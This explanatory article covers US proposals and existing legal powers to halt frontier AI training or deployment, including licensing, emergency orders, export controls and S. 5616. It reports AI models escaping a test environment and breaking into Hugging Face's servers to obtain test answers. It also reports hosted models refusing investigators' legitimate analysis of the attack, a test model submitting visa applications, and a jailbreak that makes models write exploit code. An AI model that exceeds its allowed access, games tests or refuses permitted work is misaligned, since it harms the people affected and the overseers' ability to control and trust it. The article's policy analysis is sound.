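# Legislative proposals giving US agencies authority to halt frontier AI training or deployment

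## What it means to halt a frontier model, and why Congress has been asked to authorise it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable that exist. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress has never passed a law designed to let a federal agency order one of these companies to stop, but members of Congress and policy groups have drafted several since 2023. The drafts would create halting power, which is legal authority to stop or restrict a model's training, deployment or internal use, either by refusing permission or by giving an order. As of 5 December 2026, none of the drafts is law.

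### What there is to stop

A developer trains a model by running a program that makes predictions about an enormous body of text and other data, slightly adjusting billions or trillions of numbers each time to improve the predictions. Those numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a large file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Training has no clear end, because after the first long run a developer usually continues to train the model by rewarding it for good answers and completed tasks, sometimes on versions that customers already use.

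Stopping a training run is technically easy. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so an interruption delays them and leaves chips idle but loses very little of the work. Stopping the run is also a weak measure on its own, because the company can resume from the last saved copy or start using that copy as a model. An order to stop training therefore has to cover the saved weights as well.

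Deployment means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. Most frontier models are hosted, which means the weights stay on servers the developer controls and users send requests over the internet. The developer can withdraw or restore a hosted model quickly, though customers who have built products on it will suffer in between. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so a halt does little unless it comes before publication. A later order can stop the developer from publishing the next version, but it can't retrieve the copies on other people's machines.

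Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, released or not, for work such as writing code, running experiments or helping to build the next model. To halt it, the government would have to bar a company from running its own model on its own computers. Customers would not notice whether the company had obeyed, so enforcement would depend on inspections or reports from staff.

The drafts also need a way to pick out which models they reach, and the figure that recurs in this debate is 10^26 operations. An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, one addition or one multiplication, and the figure counts all of them over the whole of training. A common rule of thumb puts the total at

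C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. A model with one trillion weights, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, comes out at roughly 10^26. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need nearly 8,000 years for that; 100,000 such chips would need about a month. So the number measures how much work went into a model. It is only a proxy for what the model can do, and some bills count dollars instead.

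### Why an agency needs a statute

A US agency can do only what Congress has authorised it to do by statute. The Supreme Court applied a similar limit to the president in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Two recent decisions make it riskier for an agency to stretch an old statute to cover a new problem. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear congressional authorisation for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance, and in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

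An order to shut down a leading company's main product would very likely be challenged in court, where a judge would first ask which statute allows it. Existing laws give the government some of this authority, as the export restrictions of June 2026 showed, but Congress wrote them for other purposes. President Trump thinks they are enough. He wrote in September that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", in a post quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, disagreed when he argued for his own bill, saying the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut a rogue model down, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

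The proposals use five kinds of halting power, and several bills combine them:

- A licence is official permission that a developer must hold before it trains or releases a model, so that the model stays halted until an agency says yes.
- A mandatory test makes release, or sometimes internal use, wait until the government or an approved outside body has examined the model.
- An emergency order is a binding instruction, issued on a finding of urgent danger, to suspend or restrict a model that a company is already building or using.
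- A shutdown requirement obliges developers to build the technical means of switching a model off and lets an official order them to use it after a serious incident.
- A statutory pause or ban stops a whole class of work by force of the law itself, with no finding about any particular model.

### From framework to law

Press reports use "bill" loosely, for texts with very different standing. A policy framework describes what a law should do but has no legal text to vote on. A discussion draft has legal text, which its sponsors circulate for comment before filing a bill. An introduced bill has a number (prefixed H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate) and goes to a committee, where most bills stay. It becomes law only if both chambers pass identical text and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto. Any bill that has not completed this process expires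 when the two-year Congress ends. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released the first prominent proposal, a framework that called for an independent body to license advanced models. The next month, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which made that threshold familiar. The order gave the government no power to stop those runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

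In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published model legislation that included emergency powers. That year a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney proposed a framework in April and introduced a bill in December, which lapsed within weeks. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) recounts that a Senate working group on AI, formed by Chuck Schumer, recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, and that Congress did little to follow up. Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the issue in September 2025, introducing a bill for a testing programme in the Energy Department.

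House members introduced two more bills on 23 July 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. That version covered transparency, outside audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Two days earlier, OpenAI had given them an example they could cite.

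### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and did not yet know whose AI was responsible (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as its own models. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure how well they could attack computer systems. The models got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

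OpenAI's later technical report revealed a more serious breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories and broken into OpenAI's internal systems. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff investigated and let the evaluation continue. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told a Senate subcommittee that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI launched eventually took part in the break-in (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

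This was a fairly plain loss of control, because the models acted against their developer's intentions and for a while nobody stopped them. A law that regulates only releases would not have applied, since the intrusion was driven mainly by a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An emergency power over internal use could have covered the prototype, but only if the agency had known about the June alert, which went to OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI eventually halted the prototype voluntarily by deactivating it, encrypting it and cutting off its researchers' access.

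Hugging Face's investigators first tried hosted frontier models, which refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines, so an order to a hosting company could not have stopped their work.

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the incident at once, but it can't have inspired the bill, because the draft is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything in public. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's duty to report incidents also excludes events during structured testing, which is how this one began. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the original FRONTIER Act, Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER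 Act* (2026). In September Hawley opened an investigation, Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded that federal cybersecurity agencies get access to safety information about OpenAI's models, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules.

Many lawmakers took the incident seriously without concluding that an agency should be able to halt a model. At the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, Hawley focused on liability, arguing that a company should pay for damage its system causes. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, objected that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts its internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents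 never become public. That is a problem for any proposal that requires an official to learn of a danger before acting on it.

### Where the bills stand

None of this produced a vote on authority to halt a frontier model. In mid-September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China; Roll Call found no bill with a critical mass of support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that the law firm updated in August, includes only one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which concerns sexually exploitative images.

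Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and, on an early estimate, about 255 House seats, according to Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026). From January they will control the committees, which can hold hearings and compel testimony. Trahan plans legislation to have independent experts test leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Senate Democrats have begun to argue over how to move fast, and one senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

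The strongest proposals so far appeared around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which relies on licensing. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would allow emergency orders, and Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would let the government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revision.

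With a month left in this Congress, these texts are best read as opening positions for the next one, where any introduced bill will need a new number. Passing one would still be difficult. Based on early counts, Democrats would need about six Republican senators to end a filibuster. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules for AI, and overriding his veto would take about 13 Republicans in the Senate and 35 in the House if every member voted. But Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that legislation was much more likely than people expect. He said a crisis could change enough votes, and Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a routine bill that Congress must pass every year.

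## What the government can already stop without a new law

The Trump administration restricted leading AI models twice in June 2026 without a law written for that purpose. It used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch simply by asking. Both methods worked quickly, but the export controls had a doubtful legal basis and the request had none. A bill that gives agencies the power to halt AI training or deployment has to improve on these methods.

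### The letter to Anthropic

Export controls restrict the sending of sensitive goods, software and know-how abroad. For items with both civilian and military uses, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and an exporter looks up whether its product needs a licence for a given destination. But BIS can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for certain transactions, even if the published rules would allow them. BIS has sent such letters fairly often to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

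Export regulations cover some transfers of technology within the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an employee who is a Canadian citizen, the regulations treat that as an export to Canada. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal charges in the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

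The dispute was about a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Another US company had warned senior officials that researchers could use one to make the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's response to the warning, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

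Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

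### Was the letter lawful?

Lutnick relied on a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

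The firm's other doubts concern what counts as an export. Earlier controls on AI applied to model weights or source code, which a foreign buyer could obtain and run. Customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands, and those opinions are still on its website. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access, which there would be little need for if BIS already had it.

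The government could reply that if a model will write working attack code on request, its answers may themselves be sensitive technology, and a foreign user who gets them has received something worth controlling. That is a better argument for restricting the dangerous answers than for restricting the whole model, which also does harmless work such as drafting emails.

No court had settled the question by the time the restrictions ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Once Lutnick withdrew the requirement, the court may have had nothing left to decide. The next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty and will probably comply before challenging it.

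### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI received no letter of this kind, but in late June the White House's cybersecurity and science-policy offices asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

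OpenAI had already been previewing the model to officials for about a month. On 26 June it opened a limited preview to around 20 companies. In a memo described by Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said its situation, unlike Anthropic's, was voluntary, although the company also said it preferred not to stagger releases. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. According to The Next Web (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, and it had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

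Reports conflict on whether the government "approved" GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that the Commerce Department had signed off on the wider release. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official denied giving any clearance, saying OpenAI did not need permission. The official was right about the law, because no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the government's request came less than two weeks after Anthropic had lost its two best models because of a government letter, and OpenAI could expect a similar letter if it refused.

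Some observers think the administration already licenses releases in effect. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described Lutnick's letter of 26 June as the beginning of a regulatory regime that gives the government control over frontier releases. That description fits that summer's launches well. Saying that the government approves every release is a stronger claim, because a request is not binding and a company more willing to fight might defy it.

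### Executive Order 14409

The administration had set out a milder policy only ten days before the Anthropic letter. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs the government's electronic spying and protects its most sensitive systems, leads the technical part:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems.
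2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

Participation is voluntary, so a developer can decline to submit a model, or submit it and then release it whatever the testers find. The tests measure cyber capabilities, so they would not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to further gaps if major developers do not take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

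Section 3(c) of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means only that agencies cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence. Tech Policy Press read the clause as forbidding the "FDA for AI" that some officials had earlier discussed, named after the agency that approves medicines, but the wording is weaker than a prohibition. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. So Commerce did not breach the order when it imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later under a different law. Even if it had, Anthropic could not have sued over the breach.

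Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies a few days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they have not made it public, which has annoyed smaller labs. Semafor noted that a developer outside the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without having read the terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but stressed how extensive its procedures are, including a review window that the government manages. A mandatory system could later use those procedures, but Congress would have to make participation mandatory.

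### The SI Force and its auditors

In the autumn the White House added a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). The name follows Trump's 29 September order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Around the same time, he signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies, which he has called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

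Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology, which means a deadline of about mid-February 2027. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

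On 3 December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made pledges with firmer dates. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to announce a timetable for technical safety controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

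An auditor could make a real difference by telling officials about a problem a company would rather not disclose. But a presidential task force has no statutory power of its own. If an audit found a problem and the company continued anyway, Clayton could ask it to stop or ask Lutnick to send another letter.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Lawyers often cite two older statutes as stronger tools. One, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), lets the president block or regulate a very wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency. Presidents use it for most economic sanctions, and for years they used it to keep export controls in force after an earlier export law lapsed.

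Two conditions limit the use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act against an American AI company. The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president can act only on property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Chinese spies stealing model weights would satisfy both conditions fairly easily. A model that escaped its developer's control in a Californian data centre would fit the first poorly, because the threat would have arisen inside the United States.

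The foreign-interest condition is easier to meet than it looks. Treasury regulations typically define "interest" as an interest of any nature, direct or indirect, and a leading lab has foreign customers and often foreign investors. The Japanese company SoftBank, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI. An administration might argue that such interests bring the whole company under the act. That would be a bold reading, and courts have recently been sceptical of bold readings of this act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that it does not authorise tariffs.

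IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", a category Congress wrote with books and films in mind. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A company whose product is largely text and code would surely try the same defence.

The government could plausibly use IEEPA to cut off foreign users or foreign money, but the law does not clearly let it stop an American company from training a model or Americans from using one.

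### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to get factories producing for the Korean War. Its main power lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and fulfil them before others. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms, rather than to stop the company from training or deploying them.

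The act's power to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence is a more promising route. In principle the president could order a cloud company to reserve its chips for defence work, leaving too few for a dangerous training run. But this power is also limited. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, that defence needs it, and that the need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. It would be hard to justify those findings for an order whose real purpose was to leave the chips idle. The order also wouldn't stop anyone from using a finished model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

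The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

The Defense Production Act can help the government gather information about AI training. President Biden relied on it for the reporting requirement in his 2023 executive order, and a later president could do so again. An agency that received such reports would know which large training runs existed, but it would need another law to stop one.

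Other statutes apply after something has gone wrong. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main computer-crime law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove if a company's model carried out the break-in against the company's wishes. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum agreed to destroy those it had built from users' pictures. To do the same to a frontier developer, the commission would need to show that the company had deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, and an accident inside a laboratory may not involve either.

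### What no current law clearly reaches

| What an agency might want to stop | What existing law offers |
|---|---|
| Foreign access to a hosted model | Export controls, if remote access counts as an export; possibly IEEPA |
| American access to a hosted model | No clear power |
| Publication of model weights | Unclear, because the export regulations largely exempt published software and technology |
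| Internal use | Export controls over foreign employees' access; no clear power over American staff |
| Training | The same limited reach over foreign employees; perhaps some control over chips under the Defense Production Act |

Lutnick's letters also required a licence for "in-country transfer", but the export regulations use that phrase for a change of user or use inside a foreign country, so it does not cover the domestic cases in the table. The June letter stopped Americans from using the two models only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship in advance could keep serving Americans under a similar order.

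If Commerce had sent OpenAI a letter in time about the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, the company would have had to keep its foreign employees away from the prototype. That might have hurt the company badly, since AI labs employ many foreign researchers. But American employees could have kept running the same test on the same computers.

There are also few safeguards. Commerce did not publish its letter to Anthropic when it sent it, so other developers could not use it to learn what to avoid. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026). The second claim is questionable, because the section of the 2018 act that Lutnick cited provides for controls on technologies identified by an interagency process. The act would not have made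 the restriction expire after a set time. A company can normally appeal to the head of BIS, but his superior had signed this letter.

Export controls are harder to challenge in court than most agency actions. People who think an agency has acted unreasonably normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted export controls from it. Challengers are left with narrower arguments, chiefly that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. OpenAI would have had even weaker grounds to sue, because it had received only a request and there was no order for a judge to strike down.

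The informal route has some advantages. Commerce acted soon after the models came out, and publishing its full reasons might have taught people the jailbreak. It could also loosen the restriction in stages as it learned more, giving defenders of critical infrastructure access to Mythos 5 first. A statute that took months to produce an order would be worse in an emergency.

Still, the same discretion makes it hard to tell whether the government is acting for safety or out of a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some people suspected that the June letter singled the company out for that reason. In a statement that appears in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded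 in technical facts". The revised FRONTIER Act would go further and replace the existing routes with its own.

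## Licences: no release without permission

No law required OpenAI to wait for officials' approval before it released GPT-5.6 widely. A licensing law would have required this, and would also specify which agency decides and what the company has to show.

A licensing law forbids an activity until an official permits it. The quickest way to recognise one is to check whether the developer has to keep waiting if the agency never answers.

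American drug law once used a waiting period with a veto instead of a licence. Under a 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety evidence for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Because the drug could go on sale if she did nothing, she repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress replaced the waiting period with a licence requirement, and since then a new drug has stayed off the market until the FDA approves it.

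### Rules that resemble licences

Registration puts a company or a model on an official list. The agency learns that the model exists, but a developer that has filed the form may go ahead even if the agency objects. A duty to report gives the agency more information but likewise doesn't let it stop the developer.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, relied on reports. A developer would have to publish a transparency report "before or when" deploying a new or substantially modified model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. That rule would let a developer release a model on the same day it published the report, even if the report was alarming.

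The licences in the July text are for auditors. A federal under secretary would license and oversee independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check the largest developers. Refusing a licence would lose an auditor business, but it would not halt any model. Trahan's revision adds a power to block dangerous models. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that the bill is the frontier-model core of an earlier 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

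Binding safety standards amount to licences only if someone has to confirm compliance in advance. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the government can order a recall if they were wrong. By contrast, an aircraft maker must get its design approved before an airline can fly passengers in it. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sent Senate leaders a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for mandatory government standards and for independent evaluation of models before both internal and external deployment. It called these a minimum but did not ask for licences, so Congress could grant every request and still let companies decide whether to release their models.

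### The first drafts: a framework and a model bill

Blumenthal and Hawley's framework of September 2023 did not clearly distinguish licensing from registration. Its first heading called for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body, but the sentence underneath required companies to "register" with that body. The rest of the passage reads more like licensing, because the body could audit companies seeking licences, and a licence would require the developer to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

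The framework covered "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It set no computing threshold, deadline for decisions or schedule of penalties, although it did call for holding companies liable for harm through the oversight body and private lawsuits. It also left open whether a company would need a licence before training or only before release. Such gaps are normal in a framework, which is meant to win agreement on a direction, but they meant that a developer could not tell from the text when it would have to stop.

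The Center for AI Policy supplied many of the missing details in April 2024 with the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill that no member of Congress introduced. It would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration to sort models into four tiers of concern, with initial thresholds based mainly on training compute. Models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would be of low concern, those between 10^24 and 10^26 of medium concern, and those at or above 10^26 of high concern. The agency would decide later how to identify models of extremely high concern.

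Developers of medium-concern models would have to register their training plans and keep testing during training, in case a model turned out stronger than expected. Developers of high-concern models would need permits for training as well as deployment, and would have to satisfy the agency that their precautions matched the danger. The dangers covered included weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Developers of plainly harmless products, such as fraud detectors and weather forecasting tools, could use a short exemption form.

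A training permit applies before anyone can release a model, steal it or use it inside the company. It could therefore have covered the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. But when the developer applies, there is no model to test, so the agency has to judge a plan that sets out how much computing power and what data the developer will use, which precautions it will take, and how it will notice if the model becomes more capable than predicted.

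The model bill also contained emergency powers for dangers that the permits failed to prevent. Either the president or the head of the new agency could declare an emergency over an AI danger, but the agency head's declaration would lapse after 60 days without the president's support. During the emergency, the agency could suspend permits, order companies to stop developing or running a system, take control of hardware and, at the extreme, halt a whole class of frontier work. Defying such an order would be a crime.

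These powers are much broader than a licensing agency needs for its routine work. A company that loses a permit has applied for one and knows the conditions. With a general halt, one official could stop companies that had complied with every condition for up to two months. The drafters accepted this because an agency that has to hold hearings while a model is copying itself onto other people's servers will probably act too late. Some later bills separate the emergency power from licensing entirely.

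### S. 5616: a veto that is often called a licence

In April 2024, Senator Romney's group proposed a framework that would have required developers to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model. Licences could have come in grades, so that a low-risk model might qualify for publication of its weights and a riskier one only for use by vetted customers. The group's bill, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced that December, replaced the licence with a power to prohibit.

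The bill, as introduced, would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department under a new under secretary, whom the Senate would have to confirm. It covers a model that meets all of these conditions:

- training took more than 10^26 operations;
- the model is general-purpose, or its makers designed it for work relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
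- users in the United States can access it.

The last condition fits poorly in a bill about unreleased models, because their only American users may be the developer's own staff. The drafters presumably meant models that Americans could use after release. The commerce secretary must consider every two years whether to recommend changes to this definition, but only Congress could make them.

To "deploy" a model under S. 5616 is to give anyone outside the developer's custody access to it, including by publishing its weights. The procedure would run as follows:

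1. The developer tests the model with an evaluation that the Office has designed, then sends the Office the results and a written notice.
2. The under secretary may open a review, but does not have to. A review must end within 90 days of the date on which the under secretary accepts the notice.
3. The Office scores the results against standard rubrics and decides whether the developer has done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.
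4. If it has not, the under secretary may prohibit deployment, but must notify the developer within five days of finishing the review and must explain the decision.
5. The developer may ask for a second review, which has priority and another 90-day limit, or appeal to the commerce secretary, who also has 90 days.

The bill does not stop a developer from releasing its model between steps 1 and 4. Section 9 forbids anyone to deploy a model that the under secretary has prohibited, and a model under review is not yet prohibited. S. 5616 is therefore not a licensing bill in the sense used here, because the developer can go ahead if the Office does not respond. It would still give a federal official real power to halt deployment.

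Regulations might narrow the gap, because the secretary may set timelines for the bill's requirements. A rule requiring notice 100 days before release would create something like the 1938 waiting period for drugs. An official who needed longer could then gain time as Kelsey did, by not yet accepting the notice, because the 90 days begin only when the under secretary accepts it. But a developer could argue in court that Congress knew how to write a waiting period and left it out, and since *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to defer to the agency's reading.

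If a developer received a prohibition, asked for a second review, lost, and then appealed, the time limits would add up to 280 days from the accepted notice (90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90). The developer could then sue. S. 5616 does not exempt the Office from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the developer could make the ordinary argument that the decision was unreasonable. Anthropic could not have made that argument against its export-control letter.

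Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. Breaking any other requirement could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A leading developer might accept the fine for a profitable model, but its executives are unlikely to risk prison.

S. 5616 would give the Office less power over training than over release. Developers would have to follow the Office's standards for red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its flaws) during development, and federal cybersecurity standards for protecting the weights. Owners of data centres capable of 10^20 operations a second would have to report the centres' locations. At full theoretical speed, such a data centre would do 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The Office would know where someone could do a covered training run quickly, but the bill gives it no power to forbid the run.

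The bill limits what a review could find in two other ways. The developer runs the evaluation itself, and although the under secretary can demand additional materials, the bill does not clearly give the Office the right to run its own tests. The Office also may not require evaluations for any risk outside the five on its list. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, welcomed the bill on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". The bill covers misalignment, meaning a model that pursues something its developer did not intend, only where it produces one of the five risks. A model that breaks into other companies' servers is obviously a cyber risk, but one that only deceives its developer about what it is doing might pass.

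### The MONITOR Act

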